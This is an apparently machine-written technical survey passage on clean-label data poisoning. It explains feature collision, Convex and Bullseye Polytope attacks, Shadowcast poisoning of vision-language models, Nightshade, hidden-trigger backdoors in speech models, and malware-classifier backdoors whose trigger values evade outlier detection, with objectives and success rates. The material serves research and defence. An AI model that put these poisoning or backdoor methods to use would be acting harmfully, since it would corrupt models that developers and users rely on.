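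A single linear feature shows how an image can move so far in feature space while its pixels hardly change. Suppose an image has 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 1, as in CIFAR-10, and the feature is the sum of half of them minus the sum of the other half. The base image's feature is 30 units below the target's. With $\beta = 100$, the best poison changes each pixel value by 0.0095, or about 2.4 on the usual scale of 255, and together these changes close all but 0.95 of the gap. With $\beta = 1{,}000$, each value changes by about 1.9 on the same scale and a gap of 7.4 remains. Each value has to change less when the image has more pixels. Shafahi and colleagues found something similar with real networks, where the attack worked from any base image but took fewer steps from one with a higher resolution.

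Test-time attacks use the same kind of perturbation to make a model misclassify an altered input, and a model trained on clean data would misclassify the altered frog as an aeroplane. Here the attacker adds the altered image to the training set with its correct label. Training the model to classify this image correctly also makes it misclassify the target, as the attacker intends.

### Why the target follows the poison

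Suppose the victim freezes the extractor and trains only a linear head, which gives a feature vector $z$ the score $w^\top z + c$ and predicts the base class when the score is positive. Let $m$ be the poison's score after training, also called its margin, and let $d$ be the distance between the features of the poison and the target. The target's score differs from the poison's by $w^\top(f(t) - f(p))$, which is at most $\|w\|d$ in size, so

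$$\text{score}(t) \ge m - \|w\|\,d$$

The target therefore falls in the base class whenever $\|w\|d$ is less than $m$. If $\|w\| = 2$, $m = 1.5$ and $d = 0.5$, the target's score is at least 0.5. At $d = 1$ the lower limit is −0.5, so the target may still fall in the base class but is not guaranteed to.

The limit describes the worst case, in which the step from poison to target points directly opposite to $w$. A poison that stops short of its target may come close to this case, because the remaining step tends to lead away from the base class, which lowers the score.

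Training examples near the target make the guarantee harder to reach. Suppose an ordinary aeroplane in the training set lies at distance $D$ from the poison, and the head classifies it correctly with the same margin $m$. The two scores then differ by $2m$, which is possible only if $\|w\|D \ge 2m$. Combining this with the condition $\|w\|d < m$ gives

$$d < \frac{D}{2}$$

The attacker can be sure of success only if the poison is less than half as far from the target as from that aeroplane. This is easiest when the target is an outlier, with few images of its own class nearby.

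### One poison against a frozen extractor

Shafahi and colleagues tested the attack on the dog-or-fish task that Koh and Liang had used, with the same Inception v3 network and 900 training images per class. For each of 1,099 test images, they made one poison, added it to the training set and trained a new last layer from random weights. They stopped adjusting each poison after 1,000 steps, or once its features were within 3 units of the target's, which was the smallest distance between the features of any two training images.

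All 1,099 targets received the wrong label, compared with 57% when Koh and Liang altered one training image using influence functions. The models assigned the wrong class a median probability of 99.6%. Accuracy on other test images fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%, and never by more than 0.4. The attack was just as successful when no pixel could change by more than 2 out of 255.

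Shafahi and colleagues measured the poison's effect on the head as the angle between the weight vectors learned with and without it. The boundary rotated by 23 degrees on average, mostly during the first pass over the data. Accuracy fell very little despite this large rotation, which suggests that the boundary moved mainly in directions along which ordinary dog and fish images hardly vary.

Shafahi and colleagues warn that a perfect success rate isn't generally possible. Their head had 2,048 weights, one for each feature, but the training set had only 1,801 images including the poison. Fitting each image amounts to solving one equation, so with more weights than images the head can fit them all, as long as there are no duplicates. This made the poison certain to end up on the base-class side. With a larger training set, the head might leave the poison misclassified, and training then need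 not move the target to the base-class side either. The attack still succeeded on all 100 targets after they added cats as a third class, but the extra class also raised the number of weights to 6,144, which was still more than the 2,700 clean images.

Feature collision succeeded much less often in later tests on small images. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) built a public benchmark in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* In its frozen-extractor test, the victim takes a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, a set of similar images in 100 other classes, and trains a new head on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images. The attacker knows the extractor and poisons 25 of those images, changing pixel values by at most 8 out of 255. Feature collision succeeded in 22 of 100 trials.

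This result probably occurred because the poisons were not close enough to their targets. CIFAR-10 images have far fewer pixels than the photographs of dogs and fish, so the same change per pixel moves an image less in feature space. The victim also randomly crops and flips the images during training, which moves the poisons' features away from where the attacker put them. A shortage of weights doesn't seem to be the cause, since the head has 5,120 weights, about twice the number of training images, and heads trained on clean data in this setting fitted 99.98% of their training images.

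Adding poisons raises the success rate if the rest of the training set stays small. Among the 2,500 images, 50 poisons gave a success rate of 23%, 100 gave 59%, and 250 gave 93%. When Schwarzschild and colleagues instead kept the poison fraction at 1% and enlarged the training set from 1,000 to 50,000 images, the rate varied between 10% and 23% with no clear trend.

Han, Atefi and colleagues reported similar figures in *SAGE* (October 2026). They made 500 poisons for the full CIFAR-10 training set and attacked a ResNet-18 that the attacker knew. Without any defence, the attack succeeded in 15% of trials when pixels could change by up to 8, 25% at 16 and 35% at 22. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, but the rise fits the idea that distance in feature space is the obstacle.

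### Why one poison fails when every layer trains

The margin argument assumes the distance $d$ stays fixed while the head is trained. If the victim also trains the extractor, the attacker controls only the distance at the start of training, but the target's label depends on the distance at the end.

Shafahi and colleagues tested this case on a small version of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, that had already been trained on CIFAR-10. The victim then trained all of its layers for ten more epochs on the same data plus one poisoned frog image. Before this, the frog's features overlapped the target aeroplane's. Afterwards, the frog was back among the other frogs, the aeroplane was still among the aeroplanes, and the final layer's decision boundary had hardly rotated.

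The poison had relied on flaws in the early layers, whose filters responded to its faint perturbation as if it were part of an aeroplane. Training on the poison with the label "frog" corrected those flaws. Adversarial training makes networks less sensitive to perturbations in the same way. Training on the poison therefore separates the two images that crafting it had brought together in feature space.

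### Fifty blended poisons

To keep the two images together, Shafahi and colleagues put some of the target into the poison. Before optimising, they replace the base image with a blend:

$$b \leftarrow \gamma\, t + (1 - \gamma)\, b$$

With $\gamma = 0.3$, the frog has a faint aeroplane laid over it. Training can't easily make the network insensitive to the aeroplane, because the first layer is linear before its activation function. Whatever weights that layer learns, its response to the blend includes 30% of its response to the target.

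With only one blended poison, the network can still learn to separate the target from that frog image by some other detail. The attacker therefore makes 50 poisons from images of 50 different frogs, which have little in common except that they all show a frog and contain the same aeroplane. To classify the target correctly, the network would need features that separate it from all 50 poisons and still group it with the other aeroplanes.

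With 50 poisons, or 0.1% of the training set, the attack made the network classify birds as dogs about 60% of the time. The success rate rose with the number of poisons and fell when the blend contained only 20% of the target. For aeroplanes and frogs, the rate was 53% for randomly chosen targets and 70% for the 50 aeroplanes that the clean network had classified correctly with the least confidence. This fits the expectation that outliers are easier to move, although the margin argument no longer applies.

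The final boundary again turned by less than a degree, even in successful attacks. When only the head trains, the boundary rotates past a fixed target, but when all layers train, the boundary barely moves and the target's features cross it. This happens because the changes that move the 50 blended frogs back among the other frogs also move the target aeroplane. A defender who compares the final layer's weights before and after retraining would therefore notice an attack when only the head trains but miss one when all layers train.

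Shafahi and colleagues also tested the attack on a single target with one part removed at a time. It failed when all 50 poisons came from the same frog image, when they skipped the blending, and when they blended the images but did not optimise the features. Blending alone therefore doesn't explain the attack's success, at least for this target.

Blending also makes the poisons easier to see. Shafahi and colleagues judge that a person who doesn't know the target would usually accept a 30% blend of a bird and a dog. They concede that blends of aeroplanes and frogs don't always look clean, and that the target becomes noticeable at 50%.

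### How much the result depends on the set-up

Schwarzschild and colleagues recreated the attack with 50 blended poisons and ran 100 trials with randomly chosen classes and targets. The attack succeeded in 92% of the trials, more often than in the original tests, though they trained the network on the poisoned data for 20 epochs instead of 10. They then changed one part of the set-up at a time.

| Set-up | Success rate (%) |
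|---|---|
| Recreated attack on the small AlexNet | 92 |
| Aeroplane targets and frog poisons only | 80 |
| Normalised and augmented data, network trained with plain gradient descent and momentum | 51 |
| Normalised and augmented data, network trained with Adam | 42 |
| ResNet-18 first trained on CIFAR-100 | 16 |
| Pixel changes of at most 8 out of 255 | 7 |
| Mirror image of the target at test time | 7 |
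| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4 |

Mixing in 30% of the aeroplane image can change a pixel by as much as 76 out of 255, so a pixel limit of 8 removes nearly all of the aeroplane. Schwarzschild and colleagues show one poison made without the limit in which the original cat is unrecognisable, and they dispute that such images count as clean-label.

In the recreated attack, the victim first trains the network on clean CIFAR-10 and then trains it again on the same images with the poisons mixed in. The attacker can tamper with the data only for the last few epochs but, unusually, knows the features the network has learned by then. A network that starts from random weights has not yet learned such features. In the benchmark's test of training from scratch, 500 poisons with small pixel changes succeeded in 1.3% of trials on CIFAR-10, close to the rate of about 1% that *Witches' Brew* found for feature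 collision.

Mirroring the target lowers the success rate to 7% because the poisons collide with one photograph, not with the object it shows.

### Colliding with a whole concept

*Shadowcast* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) attacks vision-language models, which give text answers to questions about images. It covers many views of a subject by giving each poison a different photograph to collide with. Developers often freeze the image encoder when they fine-tune these models, so training doesn't change the poisons' features.

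In one test, the attacker wants the model to mistake Donald Trump for Joe Biden. She alters photographs of Biden until the encoder gives each one the features of a photograph of Trump, then adds captions that mention Biden. Each image matches its caption, so a human inspector would see nothing wrong. The model learns to connect features typical of Trump with text about Biden. After training on 50 poisons and 3,500 clean image-caption pairs, it gave the wrong name for more than 95% of photographs that the attacker had not used. In a second test, the model mistook a car's "check engine" light for a low-fuel warning more than 80% of the time. The attack changed pixel values by at most 8 out of 255 and used no blending.

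The captions can contain more than a name. After training on altered pictures of nutritious meals with captions that praised them, the model described junk food as healthy. Success was harder to measure in a similar test about whether video games are good for children's physical health, because the clean model already answered yes for about half of the images. The attack remained effective in three of their four tests when Xu and colleagues compressed all the training images as JPEGs.

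*Nightshade* (2023) uses feature collision against text-to-image models. The attacker alters photographs of dogs until their features match those of cats, but leaves the word "dog" in their captions. A model trained on them starts to draw cats when a user asks for a dog. About 100 poisons per concept were enough, even though the models trained on 100,000 or a million other images, because most of those images were unrelated to the concept and didn't counteract the poisons. On average, the attack needed poisons equal to about 2% of the clean images related to the concept, and the number of poisons needed grew in proportion to the clean data.

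*Nightshade* has the model generate "a photo of a cat" and uses the resulting images as the points to collide with. These images show typical cats and resemble one another, so the poisons all push training in the same direction. This choice of images made a large difference. An attacker using an earlier method of shifting image features needed about 800 poisons, roughly as many as with plainly mislabelled pictures. *Nightshade* also keeps only captions that are mainly about dogs.

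Some people have used collisions to protect themselves from face recognition. Goldblum and colleagues describe Fawkes, a tool that alters a person's photographs before they post them, so that a model trained on them won't recognise the person in unaltered ones. It worked against classifiers trained on small datasets, but later research found it ineffective against real systems.

### Many labels on one point

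In active learning, a model selects which unlabelled examples a person should label next, usually those whose labels are hardest for it to predict. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Active Transfer Learning* (Müller and Böttinger, 2021) uses collision to control this selection. The attacker moves images from all ten classes to a single point in feature space, the zero vector, rather than moving one class next to a target. The objective is almost the same as before, with the zero vector in place of $f(t)$.

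Human annotators then label the images correctly, as birds, horses, deer and so on. The head receives identical features with ten different labels, so the best it can do is give each label a probability of one tenth. Its uncertainty for those features stays at the maximum however many poisons the annotators label, so the model keeps selecting more of them for labeling.

In a test with 96-by-96-pixel photographs, poisons made up about an eighth of the pool from which the model selected images to be labelled. The model started with 20 clean labelled images and selected 500 more, all of them poisons. Accuracy was 35%, compared with 86% when the pool contained no poisons. The attack was less effective against a two-layer head, where 86% of the selected images were poisons and accuracy fell from 84% to 70%. The attack also reduced the one-layer head's accuracy on recordings of spoken commands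 from 25% to 14%.

Much of the damage probably comes from the wasted labels. A one-layer head multiplies each feature by a weight, so an example whose features are all zero can't change any of the weights, only the constant offsets. The model therefore learns from little more than its first 20 images.

The attacker needs to know the extractor but not the head or the rule for choosing examples. Training the extractor along with the head stopped the attack completely, as it did with the single poisoned frog. Müller and Böttinger point out that this is hard at the start of active learning, when there are too few labels to train a large network without overfitting.

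### Collisions with a hidden trigger

Collision can also plant a backdoor without a visible trigger in the training data. The attacker adds a trigger to examples from another class, computes their features, and moves base-class examples to those features. The attacker adds only the moved examples to the training set, with correct labels, and doesn't use the trigger until test time. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested a version for images, which succeeded in 69% of trials in its original setting but only 10% on their frozen-extractor benchmark.

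*DRL-CLBA* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) applies feature collision to speech models. A neural network hides a trigger sound in recordings of one class, and the attacker perturbs recordings of the base class step by step to move their features toward those of the triggered recordings. To choose each perturbation, the attacker trains a second model by reinforcement learning instead of following the gradient of the feature distance. This model receives the current features, the features to be matched, the distance between them, and how far the recording has moved from the original. Its reward rises as the feature distance shrinks and falls as the recording changes, with a bonus while the classifier still assigns the correct label.

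With a poison fraction of 0.8%, the trigger worked on 85–93% of spoken commands, depending on the dataset and classifier. It worked on 86–92% of recordings in speaker recognition tests and 72–86% in emotion recognition tests. Without the bonus for a correct label, success against one command classifier fell from 88% to 75%, so closeness in feature space was not enough by itself. Once the second model has learned to choose perturbations, the attacker needs only the classifier's features, not its gradients, to make poisons. The advantage is smaller when gradients are available. After 100 steps, the new method reached 83% against that classifier, compared with 78% for an older collision attack that follows the gradient.

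## Surrounding the target with several poisons

Feature collision works best when the attacker knows the victim's extractor, because a poison that matches the target in one feature space may lie far from it in another. The linear feature from the previous section adds half of an image's pixel values and subtracts the other half. Suppose a second extractor does the same with a different split, so that half of the values it adds are ones the first subtracts. The perturbation that closes the gap in the first feature then raises and lowers the second by equal amounts, leaving the gap there unchanged.

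An attacker who doesn't know the extractor can optimise the poisons against an ensemble of surrogates, as the survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) also describes. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, first tried this with feature collision. Because each poison had to match hundreds or thousands of the target's features in every surrogate, the optimiser often added parts of the target to the poison, such as a fish's tail in a photograph of a hook. The attack succeeded at most half the time against each network they tested.

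### Why the target takes the poisons' label

Zhu and colleagues instead propose Convex Polytope, an attack that only requires the target's feature vector to be a weighted average of the poisons' feature vectors, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. Together, all such averages form a convex polytope with the poisons at its corners, which is a line segment for two poisons and a triangle for three.

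Let $z_j$ be the feature vector of poison $j$ and $a_j$ its weight, so that the target's vector is $z_t = \sum_j a_j z_j$. A linear head gives it the score

$$w^\top z_t + c = w^\top \sum_j a_j z_j + c = \sum_j a_j \left(w^\top z_j + c\right)$$

Because the weights add up to 1, the target's score is the same weighted average of the poisons' scores. If the head puts every poison in the base class, all of those scores are positive, so the target's score is positive too. With more than two classes, the same argument applies to the difference between the base class's score and each other class's score.

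If three poisons are at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.8) and (−0.5, −0.8), a target at the origin is their average, with a weight of one third each. A linear head that gives the poisons scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6 must therefore give the target (0.9 + 0.3 + 0.6)/3 = 0.6, even though the closest poisons are about 0.94 away.

The target must lie in the polytope for the guarantee to hold against every linear head. If it lies outside, let $u$ be the polytope's closest point to it. No poison can lie on the target's side of the perpendicular through $u$, because moving from $u$ towards such a poison would lead closer to the target. A boundary parallel to this perpendicular, halfway between $u$ and the target, therefore separates the target from all the poisons. For a target at (−1, 0), the closest point of the triangle is (−0.5, 0), and a vertical boundary at −0.75 separates the target from the poisons.

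### Finding the poisons

With $m$ surrogate extractors $f_i$ and $k$ poisons $x_j$, the attacker minimises

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\left\| f_i(t) - \sum_{j=1}^{k} a_j^{(i)} f_i(x_j) \right\|^2}{\left\| f_i(t) \right\|^2}$$

over both the poisons and the weights, within a perturbation budget. Dividing by the length of the target's vector stops extractors with large features from dominating the sum. Each surrogate has its own weights, so the target may sit in a different part of the polytope in each feature space. The algorithm repeats three steps, up to 4,000 times:

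1. It holds the poisons fixed and finds the best weights for each surrogate.
2. It holds the weights fixed and takes one gradient step on the poisons' pixels.
3. It clips any pixel that has moved beyond the budget.

Memory limits the number of surrogates, so Zhu and colleagues add variety through dropout, which switches off a random share of a network's neurons and scales up the rest. Every iteration then uses a slightly different version of each surrogate.

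The experiment used networks pre-trained on 48,000 CIFAR-10 images. The victim fine-tuned on 500 other images, 50 from each class, and the attacker altered five of the ship images (1% of the set) to make the model classify one particular frog as a ship. Each pixel value could change by up to 25.5 out of 255. The attacker had 18 surrogate networks, made by training six architectures at three dropout rates. The eight victims were newly trained networks, one for each of those six architectures and two held-out ones, ResNet18 and DenseNet121. With a frozen feature extractor, the attack's success rate over 50 target frogs was close to 50% or higher for most victims.

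The victim models trained until they overfitted the 500 images, which helps the attack because it depends on the head fitting every poison. The perturbation budget was also generous, and Schwarzschild and colleagues show a poison with heavy visible noise. In their recreation, where the attacker knew the feature extractor, success fell from 88% to 19% when they pre-trained the network with plain gradient descent, momentum and augmented data.

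When the victim trained every layer, surrounding the target in the last layer's features almost never worked. It failed every time against ResNet50, even though the surrogates included that architecture. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a whole network can learn to tell the target from the poisons because the poisons all come from one class. Their multi-layer version divides each surrogate into blocks of layers and applies the objective to the features after each block. In that test, this raised the success rate above 60% against all four surrogate architectures. The attack still rarely worked on GoogLeNet, a held-out network with a rather different design.

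### From the edge to the centre

Convex Polytope's loss reaches zero as soon as the target is inside the polytope, so no gradient remains to move it further in. In the triangle, a target at (−0.49, 0) has the same loss as one at the origin. But a different extractor that shifts the target at (−0.49, 0) by 0.02 could put it outside, while the target at the origin stays inside for any shift shorter than 0.47.

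Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020) found in *Bullseye Polytope* that the optimised weights also become uneven, because each search for weights favours the poisons already closest to the target. The entropy of the five weights, a measure of how evenly they are spread, averaged about 1.70 bits. Five equal weights would have 2.32 bits and three equal weights 1.58, so some poisons contributed little.

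Their attack fixes every weight at $1/k$ and optimises only the poisons:

$$\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\left\| f_i(t) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} f_i(x_j) \right\|^2}{\left\| f_i(t) \right\|^2}$$

This loss is zero only when the target is at the mean of the poisons. Feature collision is much stricter because it pulls each poison to the target separately. For the triangle with the target at the origin, the equal-weight loss is zero, but the squared distances that collision would minimise add up to 2.78. Aghakhani and colleagues correct Zhu and colleagues' earlier description of ensemble collision as Convex Polytope with equal weights.

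Aghakhani and colleagues tried nine uneven sets of weights to test whether the weights had to be equal or just fixed. More even weights generally gave higher success rates, especially against held-out architectures. The researchers attribute this to the target's distance from the edge of the polytope.

That explanation is probably incomplete. Five poisons span at most four dimensions, while a ResNet-18 computes 512 features, so in an unfamiliar extractor the target will almost certainly lie outside the polytope. If $r$ is the difference between the target's vector and the weighted average of the poisons' vectors, the target's score is

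$$\text{score}(t) = \sum_j a_j\,\text{score}(x_j) + w^\top r$$

The model still assigns the target to the base class if $r$ is short enough. With a single poison, this is the margin argument for feature collision. With several poisons, the errors partly cancel. If their positions in the new feature space have independent random errors of similar size, weighting five poisons equally gives an error typically 45% as long as a single poison's ($1/\sqrt{5}$). Any uneven weighting gives a longer error.

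Fixing the weights also avoids most of the computation. Convex Polytope took about 17 hours on a GPU to make five poisons against 18 surrogates, and about 15 of those hours were spent computing the weights. Bullseye Polytope ran the same number of iterations in 47 minutes. For ten poisons and 800 iterations, Convex Polytope took 603 minutes and Bullseye Polytope took seven.

Equal weights make the loss noisier under dropout, because fewer arrangements of the poisons satisfy the objective and those arrangements change with each dropout draw. Aghakhani and colleagues therefore averaged each poison's features over three draws per iteration. With full fine-tuning, this raised the success rate by 8.5 percentage points.

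### How much centring helps

Aghakhani and colleagues reused the earlier design, including the five ships, the 50 frogs, the perturbation budget and the eight victims. With a frozen extractor, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 42.5% of cases after 800 iterations, and Convex Polytope in 37.3%. The three-draw version also worked on classes other than ships and frogs, succeeding 41% of the time across all 90 pairs of classes, although it did much worse when the base class was aeroplanes or deer.

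The difference was larger when the victim trained every layer. In this setting, both attacks used the multi-layer objective with 12 surrogates from four architectures. After 1,500 iterations, Bullseye Polytope's average success rate was 18 percentage points higher than Convex Polytope's, and the three-draw version's was 27 points higher. Against three of the held-out architectures (MobileNetV2, ResNet18 and DenseNet121), the two gains were about 18 and 24 points. No version worked against GoogLeNet.

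In these tests, the attacker trained the surrogates on the same images the victim had used for pre-training. When the two shared no images and the extractor was frozen, centring the target hardly helped, and both attacks succeeded only 20–25% of the time. Better centring evidently can't make up for surrogates that represent the victim's feature space poorly.

When the attacker knows the frozen extractor, Bullseye Polytope is much stronger than feature collision. In the tests by Han and colleagues where collision succeeded in 15–35% of trials, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 95–100%. This is probably because its poisons can keep the differences between base images, as long as these cancel in the average, whereas collision has to remove them from every image within the same budget.

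### Several views of one object

To attack an object instead of a single photograph, Aghakhani and colleagues replaced $f_i(t)$ in the objective with the mean feature vector of several photographs of the object. They used photographs of cars from all angles and tried to make the victim model classify a car as a frog. They attacked only the 14 cars that clean networks recognised more than 90% of the time, which made the test harder.

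The attacker still made only five poisons. With a frozen extractor, using five evenly spaced views instead of one raised success on unseen angles by more than 16 percentage points, to about 50%. With full fine-tuning, the gain was 12 points. The victim fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network on the car photographs, so the new data came from a different source than the pre-training data, as is common in practice.

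If the poisons' mean exactly matches the mean of five views, a head that fits the poisons must give the views a positive average score. One view can still have a negative score, so averaging the views does not guarantee that each gets the wrong label.

### Where the guarantee ends

The proof assumes that the head puts every poison in the base class, but in practice it often doesn't. The table shows how often the victims' heads fitted the poisons when Aghakhani and colleagues varied the attacker's resources. The budget is the largest allowed change to a pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1.

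| Poisons | Budget | Poisons fitted (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.01 | 96 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 82 | 33 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 84 | 42.5 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 86 | 43 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 82 | 28 |
| 7 | 0.1 | 87 | 49.5 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 89 | 58 |

With the smallest budget, the head fitted almost all the poisons, but they had barely moved from their base images and so could not surround the target. Above a budget of 0.05, the poisons' average came no closer to the target, and success hardly changed. Aghakhani and colleagues found that most of the remaining failures occurred because the training set contained clean images of the target's own class close to the target. The head put the target, and often a few of the poisons, in that class. Using more poisons helps because they are more likely to outnumber these clean images.

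The attack can still succeed if the head misclassifies one of the poisons. If the scores in the triangle were 0.9, −0.3 and 0.6, the target would still score their average, 0.4. Equal weights limit the harm from any one misclassified poison, which could outweigh the others if the weights were uneven.

Some targets are much harder to attack than others. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ranked test images by how consistently clean networks classified them during training. When the attacker knew the feature extractor and it stayed frozen, Bullseye Polytope succeeded on 95% of the least consistent targets and 50% of the most consistent, while feature collision succeeded on 28% and 1%. They chose only targets that the clean networks classified correctly at the end of training, so none of these successes was an error the model would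 have made anyway.

The proof also fails for a non-linear head, even one that fits every poison. For example, a head that gives a feature vector $z$ the score $\|z\|^2 - 0.5$ has a circular decision boundary around the origin. The three poisons in the example score 0.5, 0.39 and 0.39, so they fall in the base class. The target, at the origin, scores −0.5 and keeps its own label.

If the extractor keeps learning, the weighted average that held when the attacker made the poisons may no longer hold when training ends. Surrounding the target at several layers makes success more likely but doesn't restore the guarantee. A network trained from random weights is usually even harder to poison. Xu and colleagues tested Bullseye Polytope against a VGG-13 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. It never succeeded on the targets that clean networks classified most consistently. It succeeded on about two thirds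 of the least consistent targets, but clean networks often misclassified those during training too. But training from scratch doesn't always stop the attack. On TinyImageNet, Han and colleagues changed the target's predicted label in 30% of trials against a VGG-16 by poisoning 0.25% of the training data.

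## Turning poisoned feature vectors into real inputs

Feature collision and the polytope attacks aim at the features of a real photograph, so at least one image with those features exists. A harmful vector computed by optimisation may not match any real input. For example, it could describe a program with five writable sections but only three sections in total, which is impossible. The final features of a standard ResNet are averages of values that cannot be negative, so no image can produce a negative entry. In a language model, each word or piece of a word has its own vector, and most points between these vectors don't correspond to any text.

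The difficulty of finding a real input depends on the feature mapping $\varphi$, which turns an object into its features. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, point out that when $\varphi$ is differentiable, as in an image network, the attacker can follow the gradient back to the pixels. Most measurements of a program aren't differentiable, so the attacker can use the gradient only to choose which features to change, and then has to search for edits that change them.

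### Images for a frozen extractor

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, measured how much less damage the attacker can do after this search. The victim freezes an extractor trained on unlabelled images and trains a linear head on labelled ones. The attacker knows the extractor and the training data but can't tamper with the extractor. She adds poisons to the head's training set to lower the head's overall accuracy, giving each poison the label of a clean image.

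The experiments cover two tasks. In fine-tuning, a ResNet-18 learned its features from CIFAR-10 without labels, and the victim trains the head on the same images with labels. In transfer learning, a ResNet-50 learned from ImageNet, and the victim trains the head on CIFAR-10. Without poisons, accuracy is 89.7% for fine-tuning and 93.0% for transfer learning.

One attack applies Gradient Canceling to the pixels, with a badly performing head as the chosen model. The other splits the problem into three stages:

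1. The attacker chooses weights for the head that classify badly.
2. She applies Gradient Canceling to feature vectors instead of pixels, which gives her a set of poisoned vectors.
3. She looks for images that have the poisoned features but resemble clean images.

Lu and colleagues tried two methods for the third stage. One, decoder inversion, trains a second network to turn feature vectors back into images. A plain decoder produced poor reconstructions, so they also gave it the extractor's intermediate features for a clean image. The reconstructions then looked normal, but the clean image largely determined them, and their features stayed far from the intended ones.

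Feature matching optimises the image itself. It uses the feature-collision objective with the poisoned vector $z$ in place of the target's features, and $\beta$ again sets how closely the poison must resemble its base image. The base image is the clean image whose features are closest to $z$, which makes the search easier. However, the poison takes the base image's label, which may differ from the label the attacker assumed when computing $z$.

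The table shows the percentage points of accuracy lost with 3 poisons per 100 clean images.

| Attack | Fine-tuning | Transfer learning |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned features inserted directly | 36.6 | 43.0 |
| Pixels optimised without constraints | 29.5 | 39.4 |
| Pixels optimised with constraints | 2.5 | 4.4 |
| Decoder inversion | 4.2 | 5.1 |
| Feature matching, β = 0.25 | 6.3 | 21.5 |
| The same, after removing abnormal images | – | 7.2 |

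Without constraints, the pixel attack turned the images into noise, with pixel values about 100 times larger than normal in fine-tuning and 290 times larger in transfer learning. When Lu and colleagues clipped the values to the normal range and penalised distance from the original image, the attack became about 90% less effective.

Feature matching appears much stronger in transfer learning, partly because 12% of its poisons had abnormally large pixel values. Removing those images cut the drop in accuracy from 21.5 points to 7.2. With $\beta$ set to 0.1, accuracy dropped by 33.5 points before filtering and 6.7 after, so most of the extra damage came from images that a simple check would catch. The staged attack is still better than constrained pixel optimisation in both tasks. It does about a sixth of the damage that the poisoned features would do if the attacker could insert them directly.

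Lu and colleagues find this surprising, since small pixel changes can move an image a long way in feature space. A likely reason is that the second stage can set the features to any values, including vectors that no image produces. Copying the features of an existing photograph avoids this problem.

They attribute the greater damage in transfer learning to the difference between the data used to train the extractor and the data used to train the head. The two tasks also used different networks and image sizes, so this may not be the only cause. But another result fits their explanation. When the head learned to recognise cancer in tissue scans, which look nothing like ImageNet photographs, even the constrained pixel attack lowered performance by 11 points.

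Freezing the extractor also protects against some attacks that alter every training image. Lu and colleagues tested error-minimising noise, a method for making published images useless for training. In the fine-tuning task, the noise lowered accuracy by 75 points when the network started from random weights, 26 when all layers of a pre-trained network were trained, and 8 when only its head was trained. A frozen extractor can't learn new filters for the noise, which probably explains much of the difference.

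### Programs that must still run

For software, Pierazzi and colleagues list four kinds of constraint on an attacker's edits. The attacker must be able to make the edits automatically, the program must still behave as before and look plausible to an analyst, and the edits must remain after preprocessing such as the removal of unused code. They developed the framework for attacks that alter a program at test time, but much the same limits apply to poisoned programs.

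Adding code to a program is usually safer than removing it, because the program may need the deleted code but will still work with extra code that never affects the result. Pierazzi and colleagues therefore designed their Android malware attack to only add code, which they transplanted from harmless apps.

Even an addition rarely changes one feature alone. A new function call needs valid arguments and imported libraries, which can change other features. If an object $z$ has features $x$ and the attacker wants to change them by $\delta$, an edit $T$ generally gives

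$$\varphi(T(z)) = x + \delta + \eta$$

where $\eta$ contains the side effects. Suppose a Windows program has five sections, two of them writable, and the attacker wants four writable ones. Adding two writable sections achieves this but also raises the total to seven. She may not know in advance whether the side effects will help or hurt her.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an attack can succeed only if some permitted change $\delta$ to the feature vector $x$ would produce the wrong label. They also prove that this condition is sufficient if, for every permitted $\delta$, the attacker knows an edit that satisfies all four constraints and produces exactly $x + \delta$. If she knows such edits only for some features, she can restrict her search to those.

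Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) used this approach for poisoning in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*. The trigger for their backdoor is a set of feature values, which the attacker gives to harmless training programs and later to the malware. Although a backdoor differs from the targeted attacks above, their attack is good evidence about which features an attacker can control. It is harder than those attacks in one respect, because the same edits must work in the malware as well as in the harmless programs.

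Severi and colleagues' detectors used 2,351 features of Windows programs. Most were hashed, meaning that a scrambling function assigns items such as text strings to a fixed number of counters. An attacker can't easily work backwards from a counter to a string, so the researchers discarded these features, leaving 35. They then removed features such as the total number of sections, which depended on several others, and ended up with 17 that their editing tool could set. Some files still couldn't take every value the trigger required, such as a smaller file size. The researchers skipped those files because so many other Windows programs were available.

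An unrestricted attacker who changed eight features in 1% of the training programs reduced detection of malware with the trigger to below 3%, counting only malware that the clean detector caught. The attack was somewhat weaker when limited to the 17 editable features, but poisoning 2% of the 600,000 training programs, or about 12,000 files, compensated for this. When the attacker was limited to these features and also had to compute the trigger on a different type of model, the victim model still caught about 55% of the malware.

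Choosing each feature value separately can produce a combination that no real program has. In Severi and colleagues' tests, such triggers differed from every existing program after only three or four features. Their alternative picks one value at a time and, after each pick, keeps only the harmless programs that have all the values chosen so far. Hundreds or thousands of real programs then share the full trigger, which shows that the combination is possible, but not that every malicious file can be modified to have it.

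Real combinations are also harder to spot. In *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) varied only the values of a fixed set of trigger features, with a poison fraction of 1%. They tried to detect the poisons with Isolation Forest, a standard outlier detector, and measured attack success with all the poisons left in. The table shows results for two datasets of Windows programs when the attacker poisoned harmless programs that resembled malware.

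| Trigger values | Attack success, 2018 / 2024 data (%) | Poisons found, 2018 / 2024 data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rare values | 98 / 99 | 100 / 100 |
| Values at the 95th percentile | 94 / 93 | 6 / 29 |
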